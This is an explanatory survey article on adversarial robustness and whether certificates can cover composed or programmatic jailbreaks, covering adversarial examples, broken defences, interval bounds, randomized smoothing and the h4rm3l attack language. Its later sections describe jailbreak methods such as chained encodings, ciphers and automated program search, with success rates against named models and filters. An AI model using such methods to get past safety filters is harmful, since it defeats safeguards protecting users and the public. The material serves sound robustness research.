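# Can robustness to composed and programmatic attacks be certified?

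## Adversarial inputs, jailbreaks and the search for guarantees

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to behave correctly even when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Research on it began with spam filters and malware detectors in the 2000s, grew quickly after 2013 with work on image recognition, and now includes language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. Most evidence about robustness comes from tests in which researchers try a number of attacks and count how many succeed. Some researchers also want a certificate, a proof that a model behaves correctly on every input in a stated set. Certificates exist for small changes to an input, but it is much less clear whether they can cover attackers who combine changes or write programs to do so.

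### What the models compute

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier receives a picture as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, and returns a label such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a score for every label and return the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until it labels a large collection of examples correctly. Training does not directly constrain how the network labels inputs between and around those examples.

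Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a short string, often a word or a piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each step resembles classification, with the vocabulary as the list of labels. The input text is called the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of only twenty tokens, so nobody can establish how a model behaves by trying them all.

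### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture x that a network f labelled correctly, picked a wrong label t, and searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = t. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a set of these altered pictures "ostrich", whatever they showed.

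Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker can often prepare an attack on one model and use it on another.

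*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example for an input x as an input x′ that is close to x under some chosen distance measure and that the classifier gives a label other than x's true label. At first, people were puzzled that such inputs exist. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, with weights of average size m. Changing every input number by a tiny amount ε, each in the direction that raises the score, raises it by εmn in total. A colour picture may have 150,000 input numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

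A reader can see every altered letter, so text has no exact counterpart to an invisible change. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) sort attacks on text by whether they alter characters, words, sentences or a mixture of these. An attack must usually preserve the text's meaning, and with it the right answer. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, a widely used language network, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative after replacing some of the words with near-synonyms. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, although the swaps changed only 6.1% of the words, or about thirteen in a review of average length.

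Newer models that reason step by step have similar but milder weaknesses. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) appended irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems. One problem asks for the chance of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips when the first two come up heads. Adding a remark about how much cats sleep changed the answer from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, erred on 1.5% of the unaltered problems. Its error rate rose to 4.5% when a failure under any of three added sentences counted as an error, which gives the attacker three tries. The cat sentence alone did not change R1's error rate, although the paper's abstract reports more than a doubling.

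### Jailbreaks, filters and attack success rates

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, treats jailbreaks as the language-model version of adversarial examples and calls the underlying problem unsolved. An adversarial image is close to an ordinary one, but a jailbreak may run to several pages and share almost no words with the plain request it replaces. This difference matters for proofs, because only the attacker's purpose stays fixed. Prompt injection is a related attack in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page.

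Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, over a stated set of requests and attacks, in which the model gives the harmful output. Another language model usually judges which outputs count as harmful. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes JailbreakBench, a benchmark of one hundred harmful behaviours in ten categories, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. A success rate thus depends on the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the judge. A rate of 1% on last year's attacks may be a poor predictor of the rate on next year's.

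In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker so that developers learn of weaknesses before others exploit them. A filter is a separate program that accepts or rejects prompts or outputs. Filters are popular because developers can add them without retraining the model. But a filter is usually a classifier itself, so it can have adversarial examples too.

### Broken defences, 2013 to 2018

The early contest between attacks and defences for image classifiers shaped how the field judges a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues began with what became known as adversarial training, in which they generated adversarial examples during training and taught the network to label them correctly. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate under their own fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but stronger attacks later defeated that version.

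Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, then reported a far larger gain. They trained a network so that its scores were almost insensitive to small changes in the pixels, and attack success on one network fell from 95% to less than 0.5%. About nine months later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without the defence. Papernot and colleagues had shrunk the gradient, the measure of how the output responds to each pixel, by a factor of 10³⁰. Earlier attacks searched by following the gradient, so they failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

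Other groups tried to detect altered pictures instead of labelling them correctly, an idea close to today's filters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) broke all ten detection methods they examined. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient, and the team broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. One of the other two, a stronger form of adversarial training that searches for the worst change inside the training loop, held up fairly well. It still labelled 47% of small photographs correctly under attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network that is not under attack.

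The attackers in these studies were adaptive, meaning they knew how the defence worked and designed the attack to fit it. After 2018, researchers began to test their own defences this way, at least nominally. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nonetheless got past thirteen more published defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

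Testing cannot show that a model will resist every possible attack. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used a proof instead. They took a small network that classifies handwritten digits and computed an upper limit on how far any permitted change could raise the score of a wrong label. The network mislabelled 4.2% of unaltered digits, and the proof guaranteed that no attack could push the error above 35% if it changed each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That error limit is high, but it holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee does not cover larger pixel changes, such as those caused by shifting a digit sideways by a few pixels.

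Image classifiers remain easy to fool in practice. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2 with altered pictures. They made the alterations with a method about ten years old, working only from public models. Their attempts to make models misidentify people or pass sexual images as harmless had success rates from 22% to 100% across six models.

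### Language-model defences against adaptive attackers

Defences for language models have so far followed the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

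Some defences that stop nearly all fixed attacks fail against attacks adapted to them. Two defences, one that sets the user's instructions apart from untrusted text and one that repeats them after it, let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. On a subset of the tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded on every task.

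Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they warn against ranking the defences by these numbers. Choosing attacks this way is right for testing robustness, since a real attacker would do the same. They still see some use in filters, which stop careless attackers, but they deny that experiments can ever establish robustness, because an evaluation can at best fail to break a defence.

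Proof is the obvious alternative, but the attacker's freedom makes it difficult. A transformation is any function that turns one input into another, such as swapping a word for a synonym or re-encoding a text. An attacker can chain transformations, applying each to the result of the last. Twenty transformations already allow 3.2 million chains of length five, and chains can be any length. An attacker who writes transformations as programs can also go beyond the original twenty. A proof that covers every pixel change of up to 0.1 does not cover two such changes in a row, which can add up to 0.2. Can any proof cover everything such an attacker may do?

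### Existence, training and proof

Arguments about certifying robustness tend to conflate three questions: whether a robust model exists, whether training can produce one, and whether anyone can prove that a given model is robust.

Whether a robust model exists is a question about all possible functions, regardless of how one might find them. There is good reason to think a robust image classifier exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) mention in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* that people seem to be robust classifiers, with a low but nonzero error rate. Goodfellow and colleagues add that a neural network with enough units can approximate any function arbitrarily closely, so networks can represent robust functions in principle. For language models, the question is whether some model can refuse harmful requests however they are disguised and still answer the rest,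 because a model that refuses every request resists every jailbreak but is useless.

A robust model may exist even if training cannot find it. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that this could happen because there is too little data, because training would require too much computation, or because nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They construct an artificial task in which a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust classifier, but any learner that relies on averages over the data, as most known methods do, would need exponentially many steps to find it. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) construct some tasks where every robust classifier is too slow to run, and others where a fast one exists but finding it is as hard as breaking a code. They doubt that natural tasks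 such as recognising images behave like this, because any task of the second kind would yield a working cryptographic tool, and it would be surprising if photographs provided one. They guess that for natural tasks the right algorithm has yet to be found.

A model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. *Reluplex* (2017) presents an early program that checks properties such as robustness exactly in small networks, and tests it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that an exact check may have to consider both cases for every unit, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of units. Three hundred units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Well-designed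 programs can usually avoid checking most of these combinations, but this isn't guaranteed.

An impossibility theorem about one of these questions does not necessarily settle the others. Even if no program can check every network, a robust network may still exist, training may find it, and someone may have a proof that this particular network is robust.

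## What a robustness certificate asserts

Every robustness certificate concerns a model f, a starting input x, a perturbation set R(x) and a property P of the model's output. The perturbation set contains the altered inputs that the proof covers. Given these four parts, a certificate is a proof of one statement:

For every z in R(x), the property P holds of f(z).

In the digit proof by Raghunathan and colleagues, R(x) contained every image whose pixels each differed from the starting digit's by at most 0.1, and P required the network to label the digit correctly. A proof for one starting digit does not cover any other, and it no longer applies once the network is retrained.

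R(x) is usually a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance of x. The certified radius is the largest distance within which the certificate holds, so it depends on how one measures distance. Raghunathan and colleagues measured the largest change to any single pixel. Much other work uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean radius of 1 lets an attacker turn one pixel from black to white. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the attacker could instead change a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A change of the same Euclidean size, spread evenly over the 150,000 numbers of a colour picture, alters each by less than one step.

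### Proofs and failed attacks

A certificate holds for every permitted input, whereas a test can miss failures. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which each pixel in a picture of an eight could change by up to 0.1. A strong attack ran for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still labelled the worst picture the attack found "eight". An exhaustive search then found a permitted picture that the network labelled "two".

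The task can also be seen as finding a minimum. For each z in R(x), the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the smallest margin over the whole set is above zero, the label never changes. An attack finds the margin only at particular points, so the true minimum may be lower. A certification method computes a lower bound on the true minimum. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) therefore say that attacks overestimate robustness and proofs underestimate it.

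A model can be robust without anyone being able to prove it, and being certifiable does not make a model robust. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the example of a linear classifier, which separates two labels with a flat boundary. A simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to that boundary, so certificates are easy to obtain, but the certified radii are tiny if most inputs lie close to the boundary.

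### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation passes the whole perturbation set through the network at once. For each neuron, it computes lower and upper bounds on the output for all inputs in R(x).

For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the score for label A. The other computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), the score for label B. At the starting input (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so the network returns A.

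If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and largest at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, because neither range goes below zero. The score for A is therefore at least 0.8 and the score for B at most 0.4, which proves that the network returns A for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs.

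In a deeper network, the output ranges of one layer become the input ranges of the next. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, input ranges with centres μ and half-widths r produce output ranges with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of W's entries. In the example, both half-widths are 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

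The method is fast, but the ranges it computes can be too wide. If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.25, the computed score for A ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and the score for B from 0 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, so the method gives no certificate, even though the network returns A everywhere in the set. The score for A falls to 0.5 only if x₁ is 0.35, and the score for B reaches 0.7 only if x₁ is 0.85, and x₁ cannot have both values. The method treats each neuron's range separately, so it does not account for both neurons depending on the same input. In this network, it certifies changes below 0.2, although the label is safe for all changes below 0.4.

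Such errors accumulate over many layers, and on an ordinary network the final ranges are often too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues therefore included the bounds in the training objective, which favours networks with tight bounds. On handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.1, they used a slower, exact program to guarantee an error of at most 2.23%, compared with the 35% that Raghunathan and colleagues had reported earlier the same year. The guarantee was much weaker on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where the limit on error was 67.96% for pixel changes of up to 8/255.

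A related method uses the network's Lipschitz constant, a single number L such that the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. When L is known, Brau and colleagues give the certified Euclidean radius as the margin between the top two scores divided by √2·L. A large margin does not guarantee a large radius, because the scores may change quickly as the input moves. For one photograph, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 that vanished within a distance of about 0.07, while a network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. This method is hard to apply to language models because standard attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

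### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g without analysing the network's internals. Given an input x, g returns the label that f is most likely to return on a copy of x with random noise added. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. To estimate g(x), one runs f on many noisy copies of x and takes the most common label.

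Let p be the probability that f returns the winning label on a noisy copy of x. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every input within Euclidean distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, provided p is above one half. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function: a normally distributed quantity has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16. If p is only 0.9, the radius falls to about 0.64.

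This works because an attacker who adds a change δ to x moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues showed that the winning label loses the most votes when f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this f, the winning label's probability after the change is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of the change. In the example, a change of length 0.8 leaves the winning label with at least 77% of the expected votes, and its share cannot fall to one half until the length reaches 1.16.

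This formula cannot be improved if only p is known about f, because for any change longer than R, the flat-boundary classifier has the same p and still gives a different label. The formula assumes that all the remaining votes could go to a single rival. If the runner-up is known to have probability at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p with 99.9% confidence. They put this bound into the formula, and the procedure abstained if the bound was not above one half. If 99% of the 100,000 copies receive the winning label, the certified radius drops from 1.16 to about 1.15. With 1,000 copies, it drops to about 1.

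Sampling also limits the radius. Even if f gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, it might still err on a very small share of possible copies, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise, so larger radii reduce accuracy. On 2019 hardware, certifying one full-size photograph took 110 seconds.

The certificate applies to g, so it guarantees nothing about f. An attacker may also be able to make the program abstain without leaving the certified radius. A change slightly shorter than R may bring the vote close to a tie, and a program that abstains in close votes will then often give no answer, even though the label of g has not changed.

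### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a perturbation set and tries to prove the property. A sound verifier never certifies a model that lacks the property, and a complete one certifies every model that has it. Interval bound propagation is sound, but the example with changes of 0.25 shows that it is incomplete. A program that ran a few attacks and issued a certificate whenever they failed would be complete, since no attack succeeds against a robust model, but it would be unsound. Soundness matters more for safety, because an unsound verifier certifies some models that aren't robust, while an incomplete one only fails to certify some that are. Verifiers that are both sound and complete exist, but they are too slow for large networks.

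Interval bounds give a deterministic proof, while a smoothing certificate holds with high confidence, because an unlucky draw of noise could make the estimate of p too high. With Cohen and colleagues' settings, the chance of issuing a false certificate for a given input is at most 0.1%. That chance comes only from the noise drawn during certification and is not the share of altered pictures that fool the model. If the estimate of p is right, the certificate holds for every change within the radius, including the one an attacker would choose. A statistical guarantee is weaker, since it limits the failure rate only over attacks drawn from a stated distribution.

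A certifier can be unsound even when the theorem behind it is sound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier by Leino and colleagues that relies on Lipschitz constants. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially the same, but a bug made the certifier compute a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. It then certified 98.42% of 10,000 test digits as correctly labelled and robust within a Euclidean distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified digits.

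They also found that the program certified any input for which all the scores were equal, and that rounding errors could make it compute a Lipschitz constant of zero. They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The design was also flawed, because Leino and colleagues had estimated the constant during training with a standard method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping that method early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius.

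### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given radius alters the label. The true share of inputs that the model labels correctly and robustly is at least the certified accuracy and at most the model's accuracy under the strongest attack tried so far.

ImageNet, the standard hard test for images, is a collection of photographs with a thousand labels, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) uses smoothing but first cleans each noisy copy with an image-generating network, and trains the classifier on the cases where this cleaning goes most wrong. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) obtains deterministic certificates from networks with up to two billion weights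 and a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Work | Kind of proof | Euclidean radius | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Sampling | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Sampling | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Sampling | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | Sampling | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
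| Hu and colleagues | Deterministic | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At radius 1, certified accuracy with smoothing rose from 37% to 64% in six years. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so their figures could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points, but the gain is too large to be due to sampling error. Deterministic proofs still give much lower certified accuracy at this radius.

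Certified accuracy covers the worst-case change to each input, but it is an average over inputs. If it is 64%, an attacker who can choose the photograph can pick one from the other 36%. That 36% lumps together photographs the model mislabels without any attack, photographs with an adversarial example nearby, and photographs on which the model is robust but the method cannot prove it.

### Stable labels and harmless outputs

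The methods so far prove that the label does not change. This property is defined exactly, as f(z) = f(x), and can be checked without knowing what the picture shows. As Brau and colleagues point out, a stable prediction can still be wrong. If a model labels a cat "dog", a certificate guarantees that it will also label slightly altered versions of the picture "dog". Certified accuracy accounts for this by also checking predictions against labels that people have attached to the test pictures, but pictures in ordinary use have no such labels.

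Correctness is much harder to define than robustness. In his lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) observes that proving an animal classifier correct would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog. Anyone who had such a definition would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this problem by comparing the model's answers on two inputs.

For a language model, people want to prove that the output is not harmful. Someone who could define harmful text exactly could run the definition as a filter and would have little need for a certificate. In practice, people replace the definition with a judge, a program J that reads an output, perhaps along with the request, and returns "harmful" or "harmless". The statement to prove is then that J returns "harmless" for f(z) for every z in R(x). If the model picks its words at random, the statement must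 also limit the probability of a harmful output or fix the random choices in advance.

This is a precise statement, and in principle it has a proof or a counterexample. But it is a statement about J, so a proof excludes every output that J would flag but not the harmful outputs that J would miss. Even if the judge is right about 99% of ordinary outputs, an attacker will look for inputs that lead to the remaining 1%. The judge, like a filter, can also have adversarial examples.

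Certifying a filter that reads prompts avoids having to judge outputs. The certified property is again a label, and researchers have adapted smoothing and similar methods to prompts. However, the filter still has to identify which prompts are harmful. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) says that one such filter's certified performance equals the accuracy of its safety classifier on unaltered prompts. If that classifier misses 5% of plainly worded harmful requests, the certificate doesn't cover them.

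### Transformations that change the meaning

A model can give every altered request the same label and still be wrong if an alteration changes what the request means. Suppose the starting request is "How do I lock a car without its key?" and R(x) allows an attacker to replace one word with its opposite. One altered request then asks how to unlock a car without its key. Suppose also that the model's two labels are "answer" and "refuse", and that its developer wants it to answer the first request and refuse the second. A model that does so fails the robustness test because its label changes. A model that answers both may pass, and its certificate would then prove that it answers a request it should refuse. If the second request were the starting point, a model that correctly refused it could be certified only if it also refused to explain how to lock a car.

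The property "the output is not harmful" does not have this defect, because it applies to each output separately. However, J now has to classify instructions for unlocking a car as harmful or not, and the correct answer depends on whose car it is. If J classifies them as harmless because many drivers lock themselves out, a valid certificate will also cover a model that gives the instructions to a thief.

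Images have the same problem once the changes are large enough. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation set that allows each pixel to change by up to 0.5 contains a uniform mid-grey picture, whatever the starting picture was. A certificate for a panda would then require the classifier to label the grey picture "panda", and a certificate for a school bus would require it to label the same picture "school bus", so no classifier can have both. For changes of 0.1, the problem hardly arises, because a clearly drawn digit remains recognisable.

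One could try to exclude meaning-changing text transformations from R(x). This is easy for re-encodings that a program can reverse exactly, because the original request is always recoverable. For synonyms, it depends on a list of which words mean the same, and a list that preserves meaning for single swaps may not preserve it for several in a row. For example, "lift" can mean "raise", "raise" can mean "rear", and "rear" can mean "back", but "lift" does not mean "back".

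## Composed and programmatic attacks as formal languages

A certificate requires an exactly defined set of perturbations. To determine whether a certificate can cover composed attacks, we must therefore define exactly which inputs those attacks can produce. We can do this by treating the attacks as programs in a formal language.

### Transformations, chains and reachable sets

Let S be the set of all strings, each of which is a possible prompt. A transformation is a function t from S to S. Suppose t₁ encodes a text in Base64, a standard scheme for writing data with 64 printable characters, and t₂ reverses the order of a text's characters. The nested composition t₂(t₁(x)) encodes x and then reverses the result. The order matters because reversing x before encoding it usually gives a different string.

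A side-by-side combination applies transformations to separate parts of x, for example by encoding one sentence and translating another, so each part changes only once. A nested composition can change the same part repeatedly, so successive synonym swaps can turn "lift" into "back".

An attack language is a formal language whose programs are transformations or compositions of them. "Formal" means that fixed rules settle which texts are valid programs and which function each program computes. For an attack language L and a starting input x, the reachable set contains everything that the programs can make out of x:

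Reach(L, x) = { p(x) : p is a program in L }.

A certificate covers every attack in L on x if its perturbation set R(x) contains Reach(L, x). Some transformations are random, such as paraphrasing a request with a language model. Reach(L, x) must then include every paraphrase the model might produce.

### Three grades of attack language

The size of the reachable set depends on what the language permits, so it helps to distinguish a bounded library, an unbounded library and an open language.

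A bounded library consists of a fixed list of k transformations and a limit n on the length of a chain, so it allows k + k² + … + kⁿ chains. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) assembles a library of 20 transformations, including simple ciphers, Base64 and Morse code. A library of that size allows 3,368,420 chains of up to five transformations. Running a model on all of them for a single request would take 39 days at one chain per second. If the model's output were deterministic, the completed check would itself be a certificate, at least relative to the judge that decides which outputs are harmful. With chains of up to ten transformations, the same check would take more than 300,000 years.

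An unbounded library has the same list but no limit on chain length, so it allows infinitely many chains. The reachable set may still be small. Three of Huang's ciphers replace letters. One shifts each letter by three places in the alphabet, one shifts it by thirteen, and one swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. Any chain of these three, however long, amounts to a shift by some number of places, with or without reversing the alphabet. That makes 26 × 2 = 52 possible results, which a certificate could easily list.

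Adding Base64 makes the reachable set infinite, because each round of encoding lengthens the text by about a third. Ten rounds turn a 100-character request into one of about 1,900 characters. But an infinite set can still exclude most strings. No chain of Base64 and reversal turns a request for help with a weapon into a request for a cake recipe, since every string it produces is an encoding of the original request.

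An open language lets programs contain arbitrary code, so the attacker doesn't depend on someone else's list. This greatly changes the reachable set.

### h4rm3l and the set of all strings

The best-known open attack language is h4rm3l (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024). A h4rm3l program is a Python expression that chains primitives, which are ready-made transformations with adjustable settings. Some primitives encode the text, translate it into a language with few speakers or rephrase it persuasively. More generic primitives include one that adds any chosen text before and after the request, and one that applies any Python function from strings to strings, given its source code. Programs can also call other language models. Doumbouya and colleagues write that the language "includes all string transformations" and therefore all attacks that work through the prompt alone.

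Strictly speaking, there are more functions from strings to strings than there are programs, so h4rm3l cannot express all of them. This makes no difference to a certificate, which depends only on the strings that the programs can reach. Take any string s. The constant function that discards its input and returns s is a Python function, so it is among the programs of h4rm3l. Applied to x, it gives s. Since this works for every s,

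Reach(h4rm3l, x) = S for every starting input x.

Robustness to the whole language, meaning that the output is harmless for every p(x), is therefore the same as robustness to every input string. It does not depend on the starting request x.

If the certified property is a stable label, then f(z) = f(x) has to hold for every string z, so a filter with this property either rejects every prompt or accepts every prompt.

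A constant function replaces the request with another prompt, so counting it as an attack may seem like cheating. Huang admits only invertible transformations, whose output a program can turn back into the input. This excludes constant functions but still allows the same replacement. The function that exchanges x and s and leaves all other strings alone is its own inverse, is easy to program, and takes x to s. Limiting the length of programs does not help much either, because the code of a constant function is only slightly longer than the string it returns. A limit of 10,000 characters would still leave nearly all prompts of up to about 9,900 characters within reach. One could require that p(x) still express the request x, but then the perturbation set would depend on a definition of sameness of meaning, which nobody has.

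The set of all strings also contains prompts that are attacks only in a technical sense. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful text that the user has supplied. A model that complies has produced a harmful output, although the user has learned nothing. A judge that evaluates only outputs would count this as a failure, so no model that can copy text could satisfy a guarantee over all inputs under that judge. A sensible version of the property has to discount what the attacker already knew.

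### How much composition helps

The reachable set shows what an attacker could send, but not how easily an attacker can find something that works. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave early evidence that simple attacks succeed more often when combined. They tested an encoding of the request and two kinds of instruction about how the answer should be worded. On Claude v1.3, the encoding alone succeeded on 38% of requests and the instructions, each used alone, on 16% and 0%, while all three together succeeded on 66%. On GPT-4, the separate rates were 34%, 25% and 22%, and the combined rate was 56%. On a further 317 requests, a longer combination succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues suggested that such combinations might be the hardest attacks to defend against because there are so many of them.

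They also found that complex combinations failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it could not follow them. An attack built from many steps works only if the model can undo those steps, so a more capable model may be open to attacks that a less capable one cannot decode.

h4rm3l made it possible to search for combinations automatically. In each round, a language model received fifteen example programs and wrote twenty new ones. Software tried each new program on five harmful requests, and programs that did better than the average of the pool joined it as examples for later rounds. Doumbouya and colleagues aimed this search at six models of 2024, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B. They collected 15,891 new attacks, 2,656 of which had an estimated success rate of 40% or more.

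These estimates are rough. With five requests, a rate of 40% means two successes. An attack that works 10% of the time has about an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in five tries, so if all 15,891 attacks had been that weak, about 1,300 would still have reached 40% by luck. The judge, a prompted GPT-4, was also unreliable. It sorted responses into refusals, harmful answers and unclear cases, and agreed with the human consensus on 78% of a sample of 122. People judging the same responses were right 93% of the time.

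The results for the best attacks are more reliable than the total count. Doumbouya and colleagues retested the ten best attacks against each model on 50 requests. The highest success rates were 94% on GPT-4o, 90% on Llama-3-70B, 88% on GPT-3.5 and 74% on Llama-3-8B, which is 10 to 50 percentage points above the best of 22 previously known attacks. The rates for two Claude models, 82% and 44%, were measured after Anthropic had noticed the experiments and added filters to the team's account.

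Attacks with more primitives tended to succeed more often, but this may be partly because programs written in later rounds had better examples to build on and may also have been longer. Comparing two versions of the language is more informative: with only the generic primitives, the twenty best attacks on GPT-4o averaged less than 70% success after 80 rounds, whereas with the full library they passed 80% by the tenth. Both versions can reach every string, but the ready-made primitives make harmful strings much easier to find. A proof has to cover every reachable string, while a test measures only how well one search explores them.

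Huang tested an attack that used chains of invertible transformations and no learning. For each of 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, a program drew 25 random compositions and gave the model instructions for decoding each one. For 84% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 88% of those to GPT-4o and 91% of those to Claude 3 Opus, at least one of the 25 attempts produced a response that the judge classified as unsafe.

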